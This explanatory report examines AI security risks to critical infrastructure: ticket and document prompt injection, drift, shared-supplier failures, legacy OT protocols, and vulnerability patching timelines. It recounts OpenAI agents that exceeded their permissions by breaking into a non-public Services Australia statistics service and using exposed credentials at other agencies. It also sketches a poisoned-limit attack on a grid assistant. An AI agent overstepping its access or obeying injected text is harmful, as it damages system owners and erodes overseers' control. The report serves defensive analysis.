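Suppose the utility installs an agent to sort maintenance tickets. The agent only needs to read tickets and draft work orders, but to save time, the IT department gives it a copy of a supervisor's account, which can also cancel inspections, change alarm limits and open network diagrams. An attacker who submits a ticket has none of these permissions, but a sentence in the ticket may lead the agent to use them on the attacker's behalf. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. If the agent can also send email, the ticket could make it send the attacker the network diagrams.

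Human approval helps only if the approver has time to think. An employee who must approve 300 actions in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, even with no breaks or other work. Thapa and colleagues use the term "speed-oversight gap" for AI systems acting faster than people can monitor or approve their actions. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarises advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, to increase agents' autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

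### OpenAI's agents on Australian government systems

An agent can also exceed its permissions without being attacked. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation in June 2026.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a breach by one of its experimental models. The company had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding the figure, it found a way into the non-public part of a statistics service run by Services Australia,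 the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

The other cases were less serious or less clear. Agents found an exposed access key for a reporting system at Victoria's health department and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. A model that queried a public crime map in New South Wales received system settings and logs. Agents tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports a further disclosure on 2 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack,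 pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the June intrusion as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 am: the agent enters the Medicare statistics service.
- 12 August: by this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally.
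- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's security staff find the email in a daily check, about 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the weakness exists.

OpenAI therefore took almost eight weeks to notice what its agent had done, and another four to tell the agency. It noticed only because it had begun to review billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI's models had also carried out that attack. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), they were being tested for their maximum hacking ability at the time.

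The company's account also changed. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency deciding which passwords to replace would need to know which version was right. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give a full account. The company now blocks live internet access in these research environments and says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently.

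The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of the disclosure inadequate. It also observed that AI developers see more of how their models behave than anyone else does. If an operator used an agent run by a vendor, the vendor would hold the fullest record of what the agent had read and attempted, and the OpenAI case shows that such a record can go unexamined for weeks. The operator's own logs would show what the agent did on the operator's systems, but those actions would come from an approved account, so an unauthorised action might look like routine work.

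The comparison is limited because Services Australia owned a website that the agent entered and had not bought or connected the agent itself. The case therefore cannot show how much a paying customer would see, and a good contract could give the customer access to the vendor's logs. The model was also an unreleased prototype with reduced safeguards, and it entered a statistics service, far from any equipment that controls a physical process. The incidents do show that an agent with a harmless task can break into a system when the permitted route fails. PM&C expects more incidents, and according to Smalley and Greig, Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations.

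### Updates nobody announces

When a vendor changes a hosted model overnight, the service can get worse for one customer, even if the vendor had good reasons for the change and tested the new version carefully.

Any model that a vendor tunes for its average customer can get worse for a particular customer after an update. Suppose the vendor tests a new version of the pump predictor on 1,000 past failures from all its customers. The old version predicted 800 of them and the new one predicts 850, so the vendor releases it. But 20 of those failures happened at the water utility, which uses an uncommon type of pump. The old version predicted 16 of these, and the new one predicts only 10.

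An update can also lower every pump's score slightly. The ranking stays the same, but fewer pumps pass the utility's threshold, so the utility sends out fewer crews. A new version of a language model may follow instructions differently, so an assistant that ignored a hidden command in last month's tests may carry it out this month. Thapa and colleagues write that it can remain unclear who is responsible for approving updates, because operators have to combine several sets of rules on security, safety, purchasing and AI. Refusing all updates would leave some security weaknesses unrepaired.

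### Drift as the plant changes

The toy formula from the first section shows how large the effect of drift can be. It gave a pump with a vibration of 5 millimetres per second a failure probability of about 0.27. If the utility buys pumps that vibrate 2 millimetres per second less at the same stage of wear, the formula gives an equally worn pump at the same temperature a probability of only about 0.07, and the utility sends no crew.

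Staff may take a long time to notice that the model is failing to predict pump failures. If a utility has 200 pumps and 1 per cent of them fail each month, it sees about two failures a month. A few missed predictions could be bad luck, so several months may pass before the pattern is clear.

Drift can also produce too many alerts. Suppose the model catches 80 per cent of coming failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy pumps. In a typical month it gives about 1.6 correct alerts and 9.9 false ones, so roughly one alert in seven is real. If drift doubles the share of healthy pumps flagged to 10 per cent, only about one alert in 13 is real. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract plant staff, add to their mental workload and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns or further human error. After sending crews to a dozen healthy pumps, a planner may reasonably start to ignore the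 alerts.

### When the supplier's service stops

The utility can also lose access to the predictor if the cloud provider has an outage, the telecommunications link fails, or the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For a pump predictor, the immediate effect is mild as long as the utility still has a fixed inspection timetable to go back to and people who know how to do the inspections. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills as a risk of depending on AI, along with the risk that staff miss safety information because the AI missed it.

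The effect is more serious where a model helps to control equipment. If a hospital's ventilation takes its settings from an outside service, the hospital needs a local controller that can keep the air flowing safely when those settings stop arriving. A partial failure may be worse than a complete one, because if the link breaks but the screen keeps showing yesterday's ranking, the planner has no reason to switch to the old timetable.

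Outages may also coincide with emergencies. A storm that floods a pumping station can cut the station's telecommunications line, so the utility would lose the vendor's service when its pumps are under the most strain.

### Many operators failing together

If one utility loses its predictor, its neighbours can lend it engineers and spare pumps, unless they have lost the same service. A common-mode failure like this can start with any supplier they share.

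The following calculation uses invented percentages to compare three arrangements for ten operators. In each, an operator has a 5 per cent chance per year of being affected by a supplier's failure or compromise. In the first arrangement, each operator has its own supplier, and the suppliers fail independently. In the second, each operator uses a different vendor, which has a 4 per cent chance of failing on its own, but all ten vendors rent computers from one cloud provider, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing. In the third, all ten operators share one supplier.

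| Arrangement | Average number of operators affected per year | Chance that at least one is affected | Chance that three or more are | Chance that all ten are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent suppliers | 0.5 | 40% | 1.2% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Ten vendors on one cloud | 0.5 | 34% | 1.6% | 1% |
| One shared supplier | 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With independent suppliers, the chance that at least one operator is affected is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, and the chance that all ten are affected is 0.05^10. The average number affected is the same in all three arrangements, so an operator looking only at its own risk would see no difference between them, but a regional authority would. With one shared supplier, most years pass without trouble, but in about one year in 20 a failure affects all ten operators at once. The middle row is the most awkward in practice because the ten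 operators have chosen different vendors and may believe their risks are independent.

Sharing a supplier can still be the better choice. A large supplier may employ better security staff than ten small ones and can repair a fault for every customer at once. If its chance of failing were 1 per cent instead of 5, the average number of affected operators would drop from 0.5 to 0.1. Whether that reduction justifies a 1 per cent chance of losing all ten at once depends on how much worse a simultaneous failure would be than ten separate ones. The difference may be small for a back-office assistant but could be very large for anything that keeps water or electricity flowing.

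Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries on the same day.

AI adds some new ways for a problem to affect several operators at once. Operators that use the same model share its weaknesses, so a hidden instruction that manipulates one operator's assistant will probably work on the others. Correct outputs can also cause problems. If ten water utilities use the same forecast of electricity prices, they may all start their largest pumps in the hour when power is cheapest and put a sudden load on the grid. Thapa and colleagues list such synchronised automation among the ways a local problem can spread, and note that maps of purely physical connections would not reveal it.

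It is much less certain how concentrated the suppliers are. Thapa and colleagues describe the market for large general-purpose models as concentrated, but they do not measure how many infrastructure operators share a model or a cloud provider. The March attack on LiteLLM gives a partial indication, but only for libraries. Operators who know little about their vendors' own suppliers cannot provide the missing data themselves. Until someone collects it, it is impossible to say which row of the table best matches a country's water utilities.

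### From a false document to an overloaded line

Real failures are likely to combine several of these risks. Thapa and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical scenario about the transmission company and its AI assistant from the first section.

In a hypothetical example, three identical power lines, A, B and C, together carry 900 megawatts, and each can safely carry 600. Grid companies normally keep enough spare capacity to cover the loss of any one line. A storm has just put line C out of service, so A and B now carry 450 megawatts each.

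1. Before the storm, an attacker breaks into a supplier's document service and changes the emergency limit of line B from 600 megawatts to 1,000. The company could stop the attack here by having an engineer approve every change to a safety limit.
2. Line A gives unusual readings, and plant staff in the control room ask the assistant for advice. It retrieves the altered page. If it also compared the page with the limit stored in the SCADA system, the conflict would be visible.
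3. The assistant recommends switching off line A for inspection, because line B can supposedly carry the whole load. The advice is plausible, since taking a suspect line out of service is a normal precaution. A separate calculation of power flows, using limits from a trusted source, would show the overload.
4. Plant staff are tired, short of time and surrounded by alarms, and they accept the advice. A colleague with the authority and the time to question it could still prevent the error.
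5. Line B now carries 900 megawatts, one and a half times its real limit. Its protective equipment disconnects it, and the load shifts to neighbouring lines or customers lose power. A fixed interlock that refused to switch off line A at this load would have prevented this, whatever the assistant advised.
6. Other software reuses the false limit to plan the recovery, so its proposals are wrong too. The company can limit the damage if it knows which tools used the document and if its staff can work without them.

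The attack succeeds only if every check in the first five steps is missing or fails. Step 3 seems the hardest for the attacker, because control rooms commonly have software that calculates the effects of switching before anyone acts. That software would have to use the same false limit, or staff would have to skip it in a hurry. The scenario therefore gives little indication of how likely such an event is, but it shows that the company could prevent a blackout without detecting the altered document if the later checks do not rely on the same source.

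### The five risk dynamics

Thapa and colleagues argue that the conventional labels for parts of this event (data poisoning, prompt injection or human error) do not explain how one altered page becomes a problem for a whole grid. They propose five "risk dynamics", which are recurring ways AI changes the security of infrastructure. The last column of the table shows how many of the 226 sources they assigned to each dynamic. A source could count towards several.

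| Risk dynamic | What it covers | Its part in the grid scenario | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders | AI helps the attacker to choose a target and write a convincing change | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways in through data, models, documents, suppliers and unapproved AI tools | The altered limit arrives through a supplier's documents | 65 |
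| Cross-system propagation | The spread of a failure through shared models, data and automated decisions | Load shifts to other lines, and other tools reuse the false limit | 23 |
| Control authority | Who or what really decides the outcome under pressure | Plant staff have the final say but follow the assistant | 40 |
| Response capacity | Whether the organisation can detect, contain and recover from a failure | Nobody is sure whether the vendor or the company should find the fault | 35 |

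The scheme is useful in practice mainly because it directs attention away from the model. Training the model better would do little about a false limit in a manual, but independent checks, limited permissions and rehearsed manual procedures would help against most of the risks in this section. The scheme's categories overlap, though, and Thapa and colleagues present it as an interpretation of the literature, not a statistical result.

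They also caution that the source counts reflect where researchers have published, not how often incidents happen. Cross-system propagation has the fewest sources, which they attribute to the difficulty of observing failures that spread through AI from one sector to another. Common-mode failure, the risk that could affect the most people at once, falls largely under this heading and so has the least evidence.

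## Why do ageing systems slow the secure use of AI?

Many of the protections against a false reading or a hidden instruction must run on the operator's existing equipment or beside it. The water utility can insist on a well-tested model from its vendor, but it also needs to know that the readings are genuine, restrict what the gateway can do, and return to its previous setup if something fails. These tasks are harder if its pump stations run on controllers from the 1990s.

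### Long service lives and lost support

Rockwell Automation sold the PLC-5, a controller for factories and utilities, from the mid-1980s until 2017. A utility that bought one in 2017 and kept it for 15 years, the upper end of the typical service life NIST gives, would still be running a 1980s design in 2032.

Such long lives make it hard to keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software inside each device. Operators need this list to find out which devices contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. Makers did not supply SBOMs in the 1990s, and the engineers who set up the equipment may have retired. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, writes that even systems that supposedly run on a custom platform almost certainly include common libraries. A system's installation date may not show how old its software is, since modern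 software now runs in systems that operators deployed 30 years ago, according to McNamara (2026), in *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems*.

Support for software often ends well before the hardware wears out. Microsoft stopped regular security fixes for Windows XP in 2014, but Britain's National Health Service still had computers running it in 2017, when they added to the damage from the WannaCry worm. Operators cannot always replace the operating system. Lee explains that medical equipment, building management systems and chemical plants are often certified for only one fixed set of software.

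An ageing system may lack a safeguard as basic as the encrypted connection an AI project needs. The encryption built into Windows XP is too old for most current cloud services, so a data historian on an XP computer cannot send its readings securely to an AI vendor without a newer device in between.

### Protocols without passwords

Many PLCs communicate through Modbus, a protocol that the controller maker Modicon published in 1979. A Modbus request contains little more than a device number, a function code, a memory address and sometimes a value. Code 3 reads registers, which are numbered places in the PLC's memory, and code 6 writes a value to one of them. The message has no field for a password or signature, and the protocol does not encrypt it. WeLiveSecurity's *Cybersecurity for the long haul* explains that this mattered little two or three decades ago, because the machines were not connected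 to IT and nothing untrusted could reach them.

The pump predictor needs only code 3. The utility wants to let the gateway read from the PLC but not write to it, but the PLC cannot apply that rule because it cannot identify the sender of a request. An attacker who took over the gateway could send code 6 with a new set point, and the PLC would use it. A firewall that blocks code 6 would help. Such a firewall is a compensating control, a protection placed around a weakness that the operator cannot fix.

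Modbus also provides no way to verify where a reading came from. Another device on the network could send false vibration readings that appear to come from a pump, and the model would process them as real. A version of Modbus with encryption and authentication has existed since 2018, but older controllers do not support it.

### Small memories and mixed data formats

Siemens introduced its S7-300 family of controllers in the mid-1990s. One mid-range version, the CPU 314, has 128 kilobytes of working memory, much less than the size of a typical phone photo. Security software for an office computer can need hundreds of megabytes. The controller therefore has no room for a program that detects suspicious commands or keeps a detailed record of them, so after an incident the utility may be unable to determine which commands the gateway sent to the controller.

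The same limit prevents the utility from keeping a backup model at the pump station in case the cloud service fails. The toy predictor from the first section would fit easily because it has only three numbers, but a model with 100,000 weights would need 400 kilobytes at the usual four bytes per weight.

Inconsistent data formats hinder automatic checks on a model's input, which are meant to catch broken sensors, tampering and drift. A Modbus register holds 16 bits, while a decimal number usually takes 32. Manufacturers therefore split the number across two registers, but they differ on which half comes first. If the gateway assumes the wrong order, a reading of 25.0 arrives as a number so small it looks like zero.

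Staff would probably notice that error, but a mistake over units is harder to spot. In the toy formula, a pump running 10 degrees Celsius above normal had a failure probability of about 0.27. If an older station reports the same temperature difference in Fahrenheit, the model receives 18 instead of 10, and the calculated probability rises to 0.45. Both values are plausible, so a check for impossible values would miss the error. A utility whose stations date from different decades may have to reconcile units, clocks and sensor names before it can check its data.

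### Strict timing and rare restarts

When a protective relay in an electricity substation detects a fault, it sends a circuit breaker a message to open. Many substations send this message over a network using the GOOSE protocol, and the strictest class in the international standard allows 3 milliseconds for the transfer. The first edition of the companion security standard, IEC 62351-6, advised against encrypting messages that need a response within 4 milliseconds. Newer relays have faster processors and can at least authenticate such messages in time, but older ones often cannot.

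A time limit this short also rules out two common safeguards for AI, human approval and a check by another system. A person needs seconds to approve an action, and a request to a cloud service usually takes tens of milliseconds. If a model influenced these messages, the only practical check would be a simple fixed rule on the relay. Both safeguards are possible for a pump predictor, because its advice can wait until morning.

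Rare restarts make it hard to test an AI component and to remove it if it causes problems. A power station may have no spare copy of a 25-year-old turbine controller on which to test a new version, and engineers may be able to install that version, or return to the old one, only when the turbine stops for its annual maintenance. Thapa and colleagues argue that AI security research often assumes offline evaluation and controlled test environments, whereas infrastructure has to keep running. Outages are also expensive. Respondents to a Palo Alto Networks survey put the average cost of unplanned downtime at $288,563 an hour (Pogorelec, 2026, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*). A planned stop should cost less, but the expense helps explain why managers are reluctant to interrupt equipment that works.

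### The paradox of integration

If a PLC has no outside connection, an attacker can exploit its lack of passwords only by entering the building or persuading someone to carry in an infected laptop. The pump predictor's gateway ends that isolation, so far more people could try to attack the PLC even though its software has not changed.

The pumps that gain most from failure prediction are often the oldest, because they break down most and spare parts are scarce. The utility therefore has the strongest reason to connect the stations that are hardest to protect. Connecting a station may expose its PLC even without a direct link to the internet. WeLiveSecurity cites an estimate from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that almost 60 per cent of attacks on OT begin with a compromise of the organisation's IT.

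However, isolation was often incomplete before AI arrived. Lee writes that staff and contractors frequently breach air gaps, which completely separate a system from other networks, to save time. For example, they set up a temporary wireless link to transfer data, and it becomes semi-permanent. Staff may even bypass a data diode, a device that physically limits data to flowing in one direction. A carefully planned AI connection could therefore make a plant safer if the project led the utility to find and remove an undocumented link.

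### How much old equipment is there?

The best recent figures on legacy OT are managers' opinions. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at large infrastructure operators. Pogorelec reports that 42 per cent named legacy equipment they could not patch as their biggest cyber security risk. Legacy OT was also the most common obstacle to seeing what was on the network, named by 52 per cent. Among those who said they could see everything, 49 per cent still listed legacy OT as a challenge, since an old machine's software stays out of date even after the operator has found the machine.

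These are percentages of managers who are worried, so they don't measure what share of controllers is old or unsupported. There appears to be no public census of PLCs by age and support status. One possible reason is that many operators lack a full view of their own equipment, since 68 per cent of the survey's respondents could not see every connected device on their networks.

Governments have counted their office systems more carefully. In January 2025 the UK's National Audit Office reported that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 legacy IT systems were to cyber attack. The government's *State of Digital Government Review*, published the same month, estimated that 28 per cent of central government systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26 per cent in 2023. Both figures are now about two years old and describe IT, so they are weak evidence about industrial equipment such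 as pumps and breakers.

### A flood of newly found flaws

Old software contains mistakes that nobody has noticed, and AI has become good at finding them. Language models' scores on CyberGym, a vulnerability-finding test, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

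The public catalogue of software flaws, which gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, has grown quickly. By 9 November 2026 the year's total was 93,450, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck. That is about 300 a day, and nearly twice the roughly 48,000 recorded in all of 2025. The catalogue does not consistently record whether AI helped to find a flaw, so the size of AI's contribution is uncertain.

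Attackers use only a small share of the flaws. VulnCheck identified 442 CVEs found by Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them, or 0.45 per cent. The true share may be higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and many of the flaws are new. Even so, most newly published flaws will probably never cause problems for a water utility, but it is difficult to know in advance which ones will.

### The Project Glasswing ledger

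Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source projects itself. By 2 November it had recorded 37,966 findings and published 7,349 of them in a ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the published entries.

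| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Waiting for Anthropic to report them | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard and found a higher share. The dashboard listed 629 flaws, about 12 per cent of the 5,087 reported, for which maintainers had released a repair. These include the 217 marked fixed. Neither percentage counts repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of the review.

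Some of the gap may reflect how recent the reports are. According to VulnCheck, 4,613 of the 7,349 entries appeared after 8 September, so many maintainers had less than two months to act. However, the number marked fixed rose by only 15 in that time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day limit without public disclosure.

Human review is the bottleneck for both Anthropic and software maintainers. In October Anthropic had a list of more than 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Maintainers must then check the reports they receive. Of 34 Anthropic reports, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones; he had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck is right that a count of findings is a poor measure of how much safer the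 software has become, although the 12 per cent figure is a fairer measure of what maintainers have repaired.

After a maintainer fixes a flaw in a software library, infrastructure that uses the library still needs to be updated. For a PLC, the manufacturer has to add the repaired library to its own software, test it and release an update, which the utility then has to install. A device that its manufacturer no longer supports will remain vulnerable even if the ledger lists the flaw as fixed.

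### The three-day deadline

The shortest official deadline in this debate comes from CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June that US federal civilian agencies must follow. It does not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies.

CISA's directive BOD 26-04 sets deadlines for fixing flaws based on whether the device is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and whether it would give them total or partial control. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that a flaw meeting all four criteria must be fixed within three days. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a security company, shows that the three-day limit also covers some flaws that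 meet fewer criteria.

A privately or locally owned water utility does not have to comply, though AFCEA, an association for the defence and technology sectors, reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to adopt the same measures. Some AI suppliers will have to follow similar rules by 7 December 2026 under FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. The pump predictor's cloud provider could therefore have a deadline of a few days while the PLC that supplies the readings waits for its annual outage.

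### How long is the wait for a patch?

Suppose the utility can stop and update a controller once every 365 days. Researchers disclose a flaw on a random day, and the maker releases a patch immediately. The wait is then equally likely to be any length from 0 to 365 days, so the average is

365 / 2 = 182.5 days

The average wait is about six months, or 61 times the three-day deadline. The chance that the outage falls within three days after the disclosure is 3 in 365, or less than 1 per cent. If the utility needs 30 days to test a patch, any patch released less than 30 days before an outage has to wait for the next one, and the average wait rises to 212.5 days.

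The directive's strictest limit is three days. Many flaws have longer deadlines, so the gap is smaller for them. The next table uses Tenable's account of the deadlines.

| Deadline | Example of when it applies | Average six-month wait compared with the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Attackers are using the flaw, and it gives them total control | 61 times as long |
| 14 days | Most other flaws that attackers are using | 13 times as long |
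| 60 days | A device with no internet exposure has a flaw that attackers could exploit automatically but that gives only partial control | 3 times as long |
| Next system upgrade | None of the four criteria applies | No fixed limit to miss |

At one large agency that CISA studied, 1 per cent of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. An isolated PLC might well have a similar share of flaws that can wait. Ordinary organisations miss the short deadlines too. They took a median of 43 days to fully resolve flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to a report by the telecommunications company Verizon cited by CyberScoop.

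For the most dangerous flaws, agencies must also check whether an attacker has already broken in. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* explains that a patch generally does not remove an intruder who is already inside. If a PLC keeps no logs, investigators have little to examine. Even a utility that managed to install the patch in three days could therefore fail to complete the check.

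### Who gains when flaws come to light faster?

Finding a flaw early lets a defender repair it before an attacker discovers it. As Lee puts it, each patch removes one more coding mistake, so software gradually improves. But an operator benefits only if it can install the patch.

To see how the gap grows, suppose researchers disclose 12 flaws a year in the software on the utility's SCADA server, and AI then doubles the rate to 24. The average number of unpatched flaws at any time is the number disclosed per year multiplied by the average wait before patching, in years.

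| Situation | 12 flaws a year | 24 flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every patch takes three days | 0.1 unpatched on average | 0.2 unpatched on average |
| One outage a year | 6 unpatched on average | 12 unpatched on average |
| No more patches from the maker | 60 unpatched after five years | 120 unpatched after five years |

Doubling the rate at which flaws are disclosed barely affects the organisation that patches in three days. The utility with one outage a year, however, has six more known weaknesses on an average day, even though its staff work as quickly as before. The flaws were already in the server, but disclosure makes them more dangerous because attackers can now read about them.

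A patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed. CISA warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Vendors are also publishing details of flaws sooner. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with serious flaws reported from January 2027, and will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch is available instead of 45. It argues that long periods of secrecy no longer protect anyone, since another model is increasingly likely to find a bug that one model can find. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, which fits this argument.

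In 335 cases out of 365, or 92 per cent, the details would come out before the utility with one outage a year could patch. Under the old 45-day rule the figure would have been 88 per cent, so the new policy changes little for an operator this slow. Anthropic recognises the problem and says it will agree separate timetables with vendors for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, but other people who find the same flaw do not have to wait.

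Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, quotes one FBI official who said that organisations could no longer rely on patching every three months, and another who said that basic security measures would still prevent the attacks of the next 18 months. The utility could patch its gateway and office computers more often, since it can restart them at night. If the SANS estimate is roughly right, this would also protect the route that most attacks on OT take. For the PLCs, Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* recommends reducing exposure instead, because outside access to a device is the only one of CISA's four factors that the device's owner controls.

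### The case for leaving old equipment alone

Some old equipment is hard to attack remotely because it has no software, like an electromechanical relay, or no internet address, like a PLC connected only by a serial cable to the next cabinet. In 2019 the US Congress approved a pilot programme to study analogue and non-digital controls as a way of protecting the power grid. Manual equipment can also speed up recovery. When attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, staff restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

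Obscurity has offered some protection as well. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that attacks on OT used to require expertise and effort that often discouraged hackers. The security experts Alspach interviewed believe that powerful AI models are removing this barrier. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more cautious. According to Ampyx Cyber's summary, it concluded that the AI attack tools in use in November 2026 gave typical attackers no capability they had previously lacked. Those tools run on cheap models, so the NCSC's assessment may not hold for stronger ones. An operator would be unwise to rely on the obscurity of its controllers for much longer.

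The argument from isolation is stronger, but it applies only while the equipment stays isolated. The utility could keep an old PLC off the network by fitting a vibration sensor that sends data to the vendor and has no connection to the PLC. The model would then lack the PLC's records of pump starts and running hours, but an attacker who took over the gateway would have no route to the controls.

Replacing the controllers in a hurry is also risky. A new controller usually has more software and network functions than the old one, and engineers have to rewrite and test a program that may contain 20 years of undocumented adjustments. If the changeover fails, plant staff must run the station by hand. Only 15 per cent of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as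 AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Replacing one station at a time, and keeping the old controller ready until the new one has run through a wet season and a dry one, would greatly reduce the risk on any given day, but the utility would rely on old equipment for longer.

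## How exposed are operators in practice?

A water utility's exposure depends on what AI it has connected and on how attackers usually get in. Both are hard to measure across a country because regulators have only recently begun asking utilities which AI systems they use, and governments publish few details of attacks on named operators.

### How widely operators use AI

An operator can use AI to do office work, advise staff (as with the pump predictor) or control equipment directly. Mistakes are most dangerous when AI controls equipment, but general business surveys rarely separate these uses. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, counts a company as an AI user whatever it uses it for, and its transport category combines railways with warehouses and couriers. A courier firm that writes advertisements with a chatbot therefore counts the same as a railway that uses AI to control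 trains.

Better figures exist for American hospitals. The US Department of Health and Human Services reported that 71 per cent of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic patient records in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2023. Such models typically advise staff, for example by estimating which patients are likely to get worse. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2023 data more closely. Among hospitals with predictive models, 79 per cent used models from the company that supplied their patient record system, and only 61 per cent reported checking a model's accuracy on their own data. Neither set of figures came from an AI vendor, but both cover AI in patient care, not in a hospital's ventilation or door locks.

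*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that utilities increasingly use AI for facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. None of these uses requires a model to control equipment. Customer service is office work, and inspections and outage modelling probably produce advice for staff. AI vendors also publish surveys of AI use in industry, but vendors benefit from high figures, and respondents may count a small trial as adoption.

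### New York's list of AI uses

On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations. Walton (2026) writes in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that the regulators saw new risks to critical infrastructure.

Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), a consultancy's account of the order (Case 26-M-0552), names Con Edison, National Grid, New York State Electric & Gas and Central Hudson among the 12 utilities covered. Each utility had until 16 November to make two filings, unless the Commission's secretary allowed more time. The first must describe every AI system, its purpose and how closely people oversee it. The second must set out the utility's rules for AI, including how it tests systems before use, how staff can override them and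 how it protects data.

Dennis Dibari, who presented the order for the Commission's staff, called it "step zero" and said he would propose that utilities update their lists as new uses emerge. The Commission's chair spoke of reports every six months, but the order requires only the first two filings.

News coverage up to early December does not appear to describe what the utilities filed. The filings should eventually allow analysts to distinguish office tools from systems used for advice or control, because each entry has to state the system's purpose and the degree of human oversight. They may reveal less about the supply chain. An entry could truthfully state that the pump predictor ranks pumps and that a planner reviews the ranking, yet omit the original model's developer, the libraries and the cloud provider. Ampyx Cyber also points out that a filing that is accurate in November could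 fail to cover what a vendor-controlled agent does a month later.

An Arizona utilities commissioner opened a similar inquiry in March 2026, asking utilities for information about AI in planning, storm response, plant operations and other work.

### AI that staff use without approval

A utility can list only the AI it knows about. Shadow AI is AI that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) examines its use at 27 Australian operators, of which ten were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. Researchers from Australia's national science agency interviewed 32 people between December 2025 and April 2026 about the informal use they had seen or suspected, the risks it created and how the organisation responded. Three researchers analysed the first six interviews together to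 agree on themes, then worked through the rest separately and compared their interpretations.

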